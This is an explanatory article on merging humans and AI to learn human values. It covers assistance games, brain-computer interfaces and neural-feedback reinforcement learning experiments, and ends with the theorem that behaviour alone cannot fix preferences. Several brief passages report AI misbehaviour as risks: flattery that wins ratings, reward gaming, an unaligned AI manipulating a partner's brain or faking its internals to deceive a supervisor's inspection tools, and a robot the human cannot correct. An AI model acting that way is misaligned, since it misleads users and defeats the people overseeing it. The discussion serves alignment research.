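# Merging a human and an AI into a joint entity to learn what the human wants

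## What a joint human-AI entity is and which problem it is meant to solve

A joint human-AI entity, or gestalt, is a person and an AI coupled so closely that they are better described as one agent than as two. Some people who think about AI safety see such coupling as a way to align an AI, which means getting it to pursue what people want. The person would supply the values, and the AI would supply speed, knowledge and reach. The phrase "human-AI gestalt" has no known founding text or author. It is a loose description that covers anything from a chatbot that knows its user very well to electrodes in the brain.

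The underlying problem arises in ordinary errands. Suppose a traveller in Melbourne tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight to Washington. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, use this example to warn that the agent may pick a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. Suppose also that on her last six trips the traveller paid extra for the shortest route, always booking late at night and in a hurry. If she talked it over with a friend for ten minutes, she would decide that she would most like to stop in Los Angeles for two days to see her father, an idea that has never occurred to her on a booking site. The agent must then choose between the ticket she asked for, the kind she usually buys, and the one she would want on reflection.

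Value learning is the attempt to have an AI infer what people want from evidence instead of programming its goals by hand. Researchers usually represent what someone wants as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. With the right reward function for this traveller, the agent could score every itinerary, weighing dollars against hours and both against a weekend with her father, but nobody has that function, including the traveller.

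### What people say, do and rate

A person's instructions are the most obvious evidence of what they want, but it is a mistake to take them literally. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives the examples of King Midas and of an AI that learned to maximise its score in a boat-racing game by circling forever without finishing the race. An AI that understands language better will make fewer of these mistakes. But people are also bad at putting their preferences into words, and a better understanding of language only partly helps with that.

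Ellis and Huang measured how well people can tell an AI what they want. They had 267 people choose between lotteries in thirteen pairs and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them in thirteen new pairs. One copy of the model Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's past choices, and another received the written instructions. The copy with the choices predicted 74% of the person's later decisions, and the copy with the instructions predicted 71%. The gap was small, but two past choices were enough to match the instructions. Instructions that an AI wrote in the same setting did about as well as the full set of choices, which shows that better instructions were possible but people struggled to write them. When people had to pick one of the two copies to act for them, they identified the better one no more reliably than chance.

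*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports a starker mismatch. Participants ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting an AI's help with a piece of writing, but urgency barely predicted when they chose that help. The effort a piece took was the best predictor, with a correlation of about 0.6, yet participants considered it only moderately important.

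Gabriel lists several reasons to be cautious about relying on what people do instead of what they say. Many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For example, the traveller's six short routes fit a love of comfort, a fear of missed connections, or a website that lists the shortest route first. Behaviour also doesn't show what people want in situations they rarely meet, such as emergencies. People choose things that harm them, and people who have had few opportunities learn to want less. The lottery experiment has a similar weakness because it scored predictions against what people chose later, so an AI earned a point for predicting someone's repeated mistake.

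Ratings, such as a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer, record a person's own judgement, but that judgement is partly about how the answer feels. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*) found that people rated flattering advice about 9% higher in quality, although it left them surer that they had been right in a quarrel and less willing to repair it. Naveed and Fain (2026, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*) gave one model different standing instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, against 60% for the model without special instructions and 9% for an extreme flatterer. Real users rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. The flatterers did not outscore the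 ordinary model, so users seem to penalise contradiction more than they reward praise, although the ordinary model was already fairly agreeable.

The third flight is the one the traveller would endorse on reflection. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) holds that in new situations people form concrete preferences by reflecting, rather than already having them. If so, the ten minutes with a friend partly created her wish for a stopover, and no instrument could have found that wish fully formed the day before.

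A definition of reflective endorsement therefore has to specify when the person's preferences are taken. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses her preferences at the end of the period, $\theta_T$, and scores the whole course of events $\tau$ by $D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T)$. The score is high when the person, looking back, would prefer some readily available revision, and low when she stably endorses how things went. But the result depends on the chosen end date, and an AI that has spent the intervening months with her may have influenced $\theta_T$. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests that preferences should not be the target, because people construct them out of values, norms and reasons, and preferences are only informative about those things.

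### A game in which only one player knows the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard technique for inferring a person's values from their behaviour. It finds the reward function that would explain what the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two flaws in using it alone. First, a robot that copied a person's reward function would want coffee for itself in the morning, when it should want the person to have coffee. Second, the technique assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but people who want help will explain, demonstrate and point.

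*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead proposes the assistance game, also called CIRL. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state of the world $s$, both players' actions, and a parameter $\theta$ that encodes what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act.

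The paper illustrates this with office supplies. Let $\theta$ be the worth of a paperclip and $1-\theta$ the worth of a staple. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A human with $\theta = 0.52$ barely prefers paperclips. If she acts as if she were alone, she makes two paperclips. If the robot started with no idea of her preferences and assumes she is simply acting in her own interest, it then estimates $\theta$ at about 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, for a joint total of 47.84 points. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.04 points, but the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. Teaching the robot therefore raises the total, even though no rule tells her to teach.

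In this model, misalignment comes entirely from missing information. If someone could write down the right reward function, a programmer could install it. Coupling is attractive under this premise because bringing the two players close enough would close the information gap. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, work out the limiting case as a step in their calculation. Once the robot also knows $\theta$, the game becomes a single-player problem over pairs of actions, and the human and robot act as a centralised "hive mind". This is probably the cleanest formal picture of a joint entity, but it assumes that the human knows her own $\theta$, which the traveller does not, and that the machine has her reward as its goal.

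A shared goal does not by itself make cooperation easy. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game in which the human's preference can change every round and the assistant sees only the human's action. Each action must both earn reward and convey information, and the players begin with no agreement on what the actions signal. They give efficient methods by which the pair can learn to earn, in the long run, a fraction $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of what the best joint strategy would earn. They also prove that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a better fraction. An assistant that could see the preference itself would have a far easier task, because it would not have to infer the preference from actions. This seems a better argument for close coupling than most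 of those its advocates give.

A robot that guesses the human's goal wrongly can also leave her unable to correct it. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show how a robot that is trying to help can lack it. In their example, a human and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the human wants shape A. Placing a block at the side is the only good move towards A, but it is also one of two equally good moves towards shape B. If the robot gives A a probability of $b$ and then sees the side move, its new probability is at most $2b/(1+b)$. Starting from 0.3, the new probability is at most 0.46, so the robot still considers B more likely and completes it by putting the last block on top. If the human puts her block on top instead, the robot adds the side block and again completes B, so no move she can make prevents it. The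 paper's remedy is a robot that interprets her move as a deliberate signal, which is enough to identify the goal in one step in this class of games.

### Older ideas of coupling

The hope of joining people to computers is much older than the worry about values. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) compared the partnership to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, whose larva lives and feeds in the fig. Licklider, a psychologist who became one of the pioneers of interactive computing, hoped that brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly" for the sake of efficiency. He had logged his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, through tasks such as finding data and plotting graphs. Machines would take over that part, and people would set the goals, "at least in the early years". The person was therefore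 the source of values from the start, though Licklider did not say how long this would last.

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) offers a philosophical argument that such a pair could be a single thing. It describes Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. Otto looks up the address of a museum and walks there. The notebook does for him what memory does for anyone else, so, Clark and Chalmers argue, he believed the address even before he looked, and part of his mind lies outside his body. The argument depends on reliable coupling, which means that the resource is there whenever he needs it. By that standard, an implant has no special status over a pocket calculator that someone always carries.

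The argument gives some philosophical support to the idea of a joint entity, but Otto's notebook has no aims, so it cannot gain from sending him to the wrong street. An AI that plans and acts can have aims of its own, and being constantly available to Otto does not make those aims his.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed coupling humans with AI as an answer to the danger from AI. In *The Merge* (2017), he wrote that superhuman AI will arrive unless humanity destroys itself first, and that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict because only one can be. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because it would put everyone on one team whose members care about each other's well-being. It could involve electrodes in the brain or people becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". According to *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), a hostile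 blog post, OpenAI led an investment in January 2026 in Merge Labs, Altman's own start-up for brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which are devices that read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or both.

The essay calls the human and the AI a team but doesn't explain how connecting them would give them a shared goal. Its evidence that the merge has already begun is that phones tell people what to do and feeds determine how they feel. In both examples the technology shapes what the person wants, when the merge is meant to make the AI follow the person's values. niplav's skeptical 2021 survey, *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, found no clear written explanation of how merging would make AI go well. niplav adds that an AI with different goals from its human partner would have a reason to get rid of the partner, who might interfere. Merging can therefore help only if the AI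 is already aligned or doesn't maximise anything.

Also in 2021, Robert Long separated three ideas that people tend to conflate when they say that BCIs will help with AI, using a division from an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg. Enhancement means making people smarter or giving them new senses. Merging means joining people and AIs. Alignment aid means using brain data to teach an AI about people, for instance by adding neural recordings to its training data. Only alignment aid is itself value learning, and it needs only a device that reads from the brain. Merging contributes to value learning to the extent that the link carries information about what the person wants or lets the person's judgement steer the AI. Enhancement could contribute indirectly, if smarter people know better what they want, but niplav points out that it would speed up the people building dangerous AI just as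 much.

### Degrees of coupling

A human and an AI can be joined more or less closely, and the amount of hardware between them is a poor guide to how closely. Someone who acts on every suggestion from a chatbot may be nearer to forming one agent with it than a patient whose implant moves a cursor. Still, it helps to sort the proposals by what the human and the AI exchange.

In conversation, the AI gets what the person chooses to say, plus ratings and any of her choices it can observe. Everything that went wrong with the traveller's ticket can also go wrong here.

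A personal model goes further. The AI keeps a detailed picture of one person and revises it with each message, decision and correction, as in the essayist Gwern's "Guardian Angels" proposal. The traveller's agent would know about her father. Early measurements show only modest gains over a generic model. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found stable differences in what people reward when they judge AI responses. But with only short histories, the estimates for any one person reproduced poorly, and personal information only slightly improved predictions of that person's rankings. Longer histories might give better results.

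Brain reading adds signals that the person never puts into words. niplav doubts that this makes much difference in kind, because someone at a keyboard can already give feedback, inspect a model or correct it, and a brain-computer interface only makes this faster. If the interface doubles a supervisor's speed, an AI that becomes twice as capable cancels the gain. This argument seems right about supervision but is less convincing about evidence of what the person wants. People are bad at reporting what drives their own choices, so a brain recording might contain evidence that they could not have typed.

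A two-way connection also lets the AI write to the brain. Elon Musk's talk of AI as a "tertiary layer" of the mind belongs at this level, and niplav sees the gravest danger here. People have long practice in resisting manipulation through speech, but the brain has no comparable defence against an adversary that acts on its neurons directly, and even a narrow channel might be enough for an unaligned AI to take a person over. A read-only device blocks that route, but an AI that understood its supervisor well enough could still shape what she sees when she inspects it. For example, it could arrange its own internals so that her tools show it suffering in confinement.

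## What brain signals could teach an AI about a person

Getting from brain activity to information about what a person wants takes four steps. First, a headset or an implant records the activity as a stream of numbers. Second, a decoder, which is a model trained on labelled recordings, turns the numbers into a guess such as "she has just noticed a mistake". Third, researchers ground the guess by comparing it with what people say they feel at such moments. Fourth, the guess becomes a training signal that raises or lowers the score of the AI's latest action.

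Suppose the traveller from Melbourne wears a headset while the agent shows her itineraries. Her brain activity changes when an eleven-hour layover appears. The decoder outputs "dislike", so the agent ranks long layovers lower. That label deserves trust only if the same pattern appeared before when she said she disliked something. The agent would rank long layovers lower even if the pattern came from a noise in the street or from irritation at the headset.

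### Four ways to record a brain

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage through electrodes on the scalp. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light into the head from a headband and measures changes in blood flow, which increases where neurons are more active. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) also measures changes in blood flow, but uses a scanner the size of a small room. Implants place electrodes inside the brain.

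| Method | Coverage | Detail | Risk or burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Broad | Blurred, but catches reactions within a fraction of a second | No surgery; movement disturbs the signal |
| fNIRS | Outer brain beneath the headband | Sharper than EEG, but 5 to 7 seconds late | No surgery |
| fMRI | Whole brain | About 1 mm and 1 second | No surgery, but the person must lie in a scanner |
| Implanted electrodes | At most 0.001% of the brain with 1,000 electrodes | Individual neurons | Surgery, tissue damage, possible rejection by the body |

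The figure for implants comes from *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), a post by Aleph, a start-up that is building a rival device. Aleph attributes EEG's blur to the way electric fields spread through the head, which adding sensors would not fix. The figure for the fNIRS delay comes from *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025). With that delay, the traveller may be looking at her third itinerary by the time her reaction to the first one shows up.

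Implants also damage the brain. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) notes that every thread of Neuralink's implant displaces tissue. The fMRI figures above come from *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, a write-up of a two-hour meeting of 16 researchers, which also uses the term "butcher number" for the ratio of damaged cells to recorded ones. It describes current ratios as far too high for recording a whole brain. Even with surgery, electrodes that rest on the brain's surface resolve a few millimetres at best.

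Signals from a tiny patch of brain are enough to move a cursor. Deciding whether to stop in Los Angeles to see one's father probably involves much more of the brain, so wide coverage may matter more for value learning than recording single neurons. Several companies are trying to get both coverage and detail without surgery by using ultrasound. In June 2026, Aleph published a three-dimensional image of the blood vessels in a living human brain, taken through the intact skull. The image shows anatomy, and reading thoughts from changes in blood flow would be a further step. Another start-up, Bridge Neurotech, raised $13.5 million for an ultrasound reader, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*. Neuralink's new patent instead covers lab-grown neurons that are laid on the cortex and grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read their activity, and light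 would stimulate them.

### Words, pictures and reactions

The most impressive decoders turn brain signals into words. In September 2026 Paradromics announced that the first person with its implant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had used it to speak in real time. She chose her own words, answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren on the phone. *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* (Myle) describes a trial in which a patient imagines speaking and a computer says the words in the voice the patient had before the illness. *Brain implant restores gestures, speech for some paralysis patients through virtual avatars* (Stoddard, 2026) describes a device that adds gestures, so an on-screen figure talks and moves at the same time.

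These devices are very important to people who can't speak, but they give an AI the same evidence about a person's values as a conversation would. If the traveller used an implant to ask for the cheapest flight, the agent would get the same misleading instruction as it would from a typed request.

Other decoders recover what a person perceives. MindEye, a system that Aleph describes, uses fMRI to reconstruct the picture someone is looking at, such as a double-decker bus or a market scene. This is closer to reading meaning than to reading speech, but recovering the image of an airport lounge doesn't show whether the person wants to be in one. Open-ended thoughts are harder to decode, and in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) consider decoding them from EEG too unreliable for practical use. They instead decode one reaction,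 whether the person is satisfied or not.

Reactions are closer to values than words or pictures are. One reader of Robert Long's 2021 post on brain data suggested measuring them on several scales at once. A joke, for example, might score 4 out of 10 for approval, 6 for cringe, 1 for disgust, 7 for amusement and 2 for excitement. Few people could report fifteen such numbers on the spot, but the reactions presumably still happen in the brain.

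Long replied by asking how to ground the readings. One could show a person cringeworthy things, then disgusting things, then funny things, and match each set of recordings to what she says she felt. That seems workable for strong, clean cases, but it has two problems. First, several of the relevant structures, such as the amygdala and the insula, lie deep in the brain, where EEG and fNIRS measure activity poorly. The reader who proposed the scales wondered whether skin conductance and fleeting facial expressions would do better. Second, the labels come from the person's own reports. The point of recording her brain was to learn things she reports badly, and in those cases nobody can check the decoder against her reports. A decoder that works when she knows she is disgusted might still work when she doesn't, but this is an extrapolation.

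### Three uses for the data

Long's post describes three ways brain data could help with alignment, most of which came from conversations with the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Long thought existing devices outside the skull might be enough, though he wasn't sure what resolution the ideas required.

The most ambitious proposal is to have a model imitate a person's brain activity along with her words. It builds on imitative amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who can consult copies of that model. With these assistants, the person can do more than she could alone. The model learns to match that, and the next round starts with better assistants. Ordinarily the model learns to produce only the person's sentences. In Long's version, it would also learn to produce part of the brain recording made while she wrote them. The hope is that it would come to think about the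 sentences roughly as she did, instead of arriving at the same words through some inhuman concept. Alternatively, the model could receive the recording as an input and imitate only the sentences. Hubinger thought this alternative a little tricky, because people don't usually set up machine learning that way.

The extra task might not change how the model produces sentences. A network could use one set of internal steps to predict the recording and another to predict the sentence, and the steps behind the sentence would then be as unlike human thought as before. An experiment could test this by training one model on words and another on words plus recordings, then comparing their choices in situations absent from both models' training. The general idea still attracts interest, and *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training foundation models, the large general-purpose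 models behind today's chatbots, directly on human brain data.

A second use is a more detailed approval signal. Some alignment schemes depend on a person's verdict. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and in approval-based amplification, a model learns to produce whatever a person with AI assistance would approve. This verdict is usually a yes or a no. A brain recording could show that a judge who voted yes felt uneasy, and training could then penalise the argument that caused the unease. Long did not settle whether this would work better than asking the judge for a score from 1 to 10.

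A richer signal could also make things worse. Cheng and colleagues found that people already give flattery higher ratings, and a decoder of pleasure would pass the good feeling straight to the AI, without the moment of thought that sometimes comes before a rating. The decoded reaction seems most dangerous if the AI tries to maximise it, and most useful as a warning that something is wrong.

The remaining use is value learning proper, in which brain data would rule out some of the reward functions that fit a person's behaviour. Let $\theta$ stand for what the traveller wants, $b$ for her bookings and $n$ for a neural recording. By Bayes' rule, an agent that has both should believe

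$$P(\theta \mid b, n) \propto P(\theta)\,P(b \mid \theta)\,P(n \mid \theta, b).$$

The last factor is what the brain data adds. Suppose that after six bookings the agent considers three explanations for her short routes equally likely. She may love comfort, she may fear missed connections, or she may be influenced by the order in which the website lists flights. She then sees a forty-minute connection, and the decoder outputs "alarm". If the chance of that output is 60% when she fears missed connections and 20% under each of the other explanations, the probability that fear explains her choices rises from a third to 60%.

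The arithmetic is easy, but the 60% and the 20% have to come from calibration, which is difficult. They are claims about how wants show up in brain activity. If alarm were equally likely under all three explanations, the recording would not help the agent choose between them, however detailed it was. Long's proposal does not require reading values directly from the brain, and it is doubtful that the brain stores them in a form that would allow this.

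Better evidence about values also helps only if the AI acts on it. A commenter on the forum page *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* rejects the idea that alignment is hard because AI would struggle to understand human values. The commenter argues that the hard part is making it possible to aim an AI's thinking at all, and that giving an unaligned system access to one's neural state is simply bad. This objection applies more strongly to anyone who offers brain data as a complete solution than to Long, who presents it as an aid to schemes that already include some way of training the AI towards the person's approval.

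### Agents that learn from brain signals

In Long's view, toy experiments with EEG or fNIRS would probably teach more than further theorising. Several such experiments now exist, and they mostly test the approval signal.

When people see a mistake, EEG picks up a characteristic response, the error-related potential. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used it to train a simulated robot arm with seven joints to carry an object past obstacles. Their method was reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and repeats those that earn reward. The arm's ordinary reward was sparse, since it reflected only success and collisions. A decoder therefore estimated the probability $p_t$ that a human observer would see the latest action as an error, and the researchers added this to the reward:

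$$r_{\text{total}}(t) = r_{\text{env}}(t) + \alpha\,(0.5 - p_t).$$

The arm gets a small bonus for an action that looks right and a penalty for one that looks wrong, and $\alpha$ sets how much the brain signal counts. The arm succeeded in 22% of attempts without the signal ($\alpha = 0$), 37% with $\alpha = 0.3$, and only 14% with $\alpha = 0.5$. At 0.5 it also collided least, which suggests that giving a noisy error signal so much weight made it too cautious. The success rates had a spread of about 40 percentage points around each average, so the gain at 0.3 is less certain than it looks.

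A bigger problem with treating this as feedback from people is that nobody watched this arm as it learned. The recordings came from an existing public dataset of twelve people watching robot actions. The paper describes the recorded segments as streaming through the decoder in sequence during training, and it is hard to see how an old reaction could be feedback on a new movement. At best, the experiment shows that a signal as unreliable as EEG can still speed up learning when given the right weight.

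The fNIRS experiments have a clearer link between the person and the action. In the 2025 study by Santaniello and colleagues, 25 people watched or steered agents in three settings: a robot that moves a block, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. The agents sometimes switched from good play to bad, and a decoder estimated how well they were doing from blood flow in the front of the person's brain. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100%, averaged 67% for two levels of performance and 46% for three. Brain signals varied between people, so a decoder trained on some people worked poorly on others. Adding a small sample of the new person's data raised F1 scores by 17% for two levels and 41% for three. A joint entity would have an advantage here, because an AI that stays with one person can keep calibrating to that person's signals.

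In a follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used the decoder to train a simulated robot. It learned the task from the block-moving robot's moves and brain recordings from 21 people who had watched or steered that robot. A comparison robot got the same moves without the brain signal. Learning improved clearly when the signal adjusted the robot's estimates of how much reward each action would eventually bring, and a little when it determined which memories the robot replayed most often. Adding the signal to the reward, as Kim and colleagues had done, made almost no difference. The gains shrank when the researchers deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, so the brain signal probably did contribute to them. The signal helped only early in training and stopped helping once the robot succeeded in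 much more than a fifth of its attempts.

These gains matter less for value learning than what the decoder learned to recognise. Its labels recorded how close each move was to what a well-trained program would have done. Santaniello and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the labels may not match what the participants thought. If a participant wanted the robot to move more slowly around a glass, no label recorded that preference, so the decoder could not learn it. The system reads people's reactions to how well an AI performs a task that programmers had already specified.

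The image experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to measuring personal preference, because the participants' own judgements supplied the labels. Ten participants each looked at 130 AI-generated pictures while a 64-electrode EEG cap recorded their brain activity. They marked each picture twice as satisfying or not, and the researchers dropped pictures with inconsistent marks, which removed many of the hard cases. The best decoder predicted the answer with 81% accuracy from the two seconds of activity just before the button press. Its accuracy fell most when the researchers removed the electrodes at the front of the head and least when they removed those over the areas that control movement, so it was probably not just detecting preparation to press the button.

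This gives a rough answer to Hubinger's question to Long about how much meaningful data a brain device yields compared with a keyboard. The decoder had 128,000 voltage measurements for each guess. If it errs equally often in both directions, 81% accuracy on evenly split pictures amounts to about 0.3 bits of information. A button press carries one bit, and a score from 1 to 10 can carry up to 3.3. For a person who can press a button, the cap was much less informative than the button, at least for this question. It could still be useful for people who can't move, whom the researchers had in mind, or for picking up reactions that nobody thinks to ask about.

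Zhang and colleagues then used the decoder to decide when a picture needed another attempt. If it detected dissatisfaction, a language model criticised the picture, rewrote the prompt and had the image generator try again. The share of pictures that users found satisfactory rose from 65% to 92% for GPT-4o and from 3% to 28% for the older Stable Diffusion XL. The researchers credit the EEG with the steady improvement over successive rounds. But the brain signal only triggered each retry, and the language model worked out what to change, so repeated criticism would probably have produced similar steady improvement without the EEG. The study didn't test this, because it compared the results with the first attempts rather than with an equal number of retries at random moments.

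### Reading lasting traits

Values are supposed to last much longer than a reaction to a picture, which passes in seconds, so it would help if brain scans could reveal stable features of a person. Personality is a reasonable test case because questionnaires already measure it fairly well. Gwern's *Guardian Angels* (2025) examines whether brain data could help train a personal AI and finds the cost prohibitive. Researchers may need fMRI scans of hundreds of thousands or even millions of people at rest to estimate the Big Five personality traits as well as questionnaires do. Gwern bases this estimate on Schulz and colleagues (2019) and Liu and colleagues (2023), who studied how predictions from brain images improve with more data.

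Reaction decoders can be trained on a dozen people because each person supplies a new label every few seconds. A decoder for a lasting trait gets only one label per person, however long the scan, so the number of people limits what it can learn. An AI that records one person for years would avoid part of this problem because it would compare her with herself. For example, it could learn which pattern precedes her regrets without knowing what the same pattern means in anyone else. But it would have few labels to learn from, because regrets are rare compared with button presses and she would have to report them.

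For now, a short questionnaire is a strong alternative to brain recordings. Gwern suspects that brain data will be useful in the long run for "dark knowledge", the things people know but can't put into words, but considers it a major open question whether it has any place in a personal AI. That seems about right on present evidence. Nobody has yet shown that a brain recording improves predictions of someone's considered choices when the AI already has her words and past behaviour, which is the most important comparison.

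### The hardware and the talk of merging

Participants in the 2023 workshop considered much larger versions of these experiments. They sorted their ideas into six groups: extracting knowledge from brains, enhancing people, studying how humans form values, interleaving human and AI thinking (which they called cyborgism), running a copy of a whole brain on a computer, and using brain signals as reward. One reward proposal would measure the well-being of all humanity through cheap, widely used devices. Another would let an AI test people's reactions to actions it was only considering.

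When the participants ranked the groups of ideas, the ones they thought would help alignment most were also the ones they thought least feasible and slowest to develop. Cyborgism was an exception, since they thought it difficult and not very helpful. These were quick judgements, and nobody volunteered to rank the costs, so the organisers did. The participants worried most that brain hardware would arrive after the AI it was meant to align.

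Neuralink's record since then supports that worry. The company implanted its device in its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024. By late November 2026 it had worked with more than 30 participants, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had just allowed it to begin LINK, a pivotal trial in people with the paralysing disease ALS. *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026) and *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman) report the decision. A pivotal trial gathers the evidence on safety and effectiveness that a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. Silverman notes that the implant remains investigational and that Neuralink has not announced the trial's size or length.

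Ashlee Vance's *LIFE* magazine story *The Merge*, which shares its title with Altman's essay, reports that Musk, the company's founder, expects human and artificial intelligence to become one, and it presents Arbaugh as an early sign of that future. The device in Arbaugh's head is much more modest. Its threads sit in the motor cortex, the region that controls movement, and software turns the movements he intends into cursor movements, so he can again play chess and video games and shop. The device reads where he wants the cursor to go, but his reasons reach the computer only through what he then clicks or types.

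Merge Labs is Altman's start-up for connecting people's brains with AI. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reported its funding in January 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* described it as still in an early research phase, with a focus on devices that need no surgery. Its stated mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". This mission is about enhancement and merging, and includes nothing about using brain data to align an AI.

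The plan still faces the problem of value learning. According to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), the interfaces will benefit from AI that can interpret a person's intent, adapt to her and cope with limited and noisy signals. Such an AI has to fill gaps in the recording by guessing what she means. If the traveller thinks vaguely of Washington and the interface returns a booking, most of the decisions in that booking came from the AI's model of her.

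## Why full access to a brain does not by itself reveal values

This guesswork would still be needed with better hardware. Suppose engineers built a harmless scanner that recorded every neuron in the traveller's brain, and an AI could use the recordings to predict everything she would ever say or do. The AI could predict which flight she was about to book, but it would still have to distinguish her values from the haste, habit or error that also influenced the booking. A result from 2017 shows that complete knowledge of a person's behaviour is not enough to make this distinction, and much of the argument also applies to complete knowledge of her brain.

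### Four explanations for a slice of cake

A woman on a diet eats a slice of cake at a party, and her AI assistant must work out what this shows about her. An explanation needs a reward function, which assigns a score to eating the cake (refusing scores 0), and a rule for how she chooses based on the scores. At least four combinations of reward function and rule predict that she eats the cake.

| Explanation | Points for eating | How she chooses | What a helper should do |
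|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake lover | +1 | Takes the higher score | Bring more cake |
| Perfectly anti-rational cake hater | −1 | Takes the lower score | Keep cake away, and reverse her other choices too |
| Short-sighted dieter | +2 tonight, −5 later | Counts later points at a fifth of their worth | Help her avoid the temptation |
| Indifferent eater | 0 | Eats cake whatever the scores are | Nothing |

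To the short-sighted dieter, eating looks worth 2 − 1 = +1 at the party, although its full worth is −3.

Most people would choose this explanation, particularly if they knew that she had asked her flatmate to hide the biscuits, but that request doesn't rule out the others. A cake lover might also enjoy having biscuits hidden from her, and a perfectly anti-rational person might ask for it because she hates it. Questioning her doesn't avoid the problem either, because what people say is also behaviour, as *Future directions for ambitious value learning* notes. If she says "I wish I hadn't eaten that", her saying so is one more act to explain.

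### The theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a theorem about this problem. They use three mathematical objects to describe a person. Her policy $\pi$ lists what she would do in every possible situation. Her reward function $R$ assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. Her planner $p$ is the process, good or faulty, that turns the reward function into the policy, so it contains all her skill, bias and forgetfulness. A planner and a reward function explain her behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$.

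The AI in the model knows the human's policy $\pi$ perfectly, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so watching her for longer cannot help. The theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that ignores the reward function it is given and always returns $\pi$. This planner is silly, but nothing in the woman's behaviour contradicts it. Her behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

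This ignorance could lead the AI to perform very badly. Regret is how much less reward the AI's policy earns than the best policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound on regret from earlier work on corrupted reward signals. Under this bound, whatever policy the AI follows, some possible reward function gives that policy at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have.

The same gap appears in Bayes' rule. To learn from the woman's behaviour, an AI needs to know how likely that behaviour would be if she had a given reward function:

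$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p).$$

The last factor is the AI's prior belief about her planner, which must come from something other than her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from facts about what is without further assumptions.

### Why the simplest explanation is no help

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this rule, Occam's razor, fails here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object.

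A planner and reward function cannot together be much simpler than the policy, because one short instruction ("run the planner on the reward function") turns them into the policy. For some small constant $c$, every pair that explains the behaviour therefore satisfies

$$K(p, R) \ge K(\pi) - c.$$

Three pairs come very close to this minimum, because a few extra instructions are enough to build them from the policy:

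- The planner always returns $\pi$, and the reward function is zero everywhere. The woman wants nothing, so a helper has nothing to do.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate score, and the reward function gives 1 point to whatever she would do and 0 to everything else. Her life is already perfect.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate score, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever she would do. She could hardly do worse.

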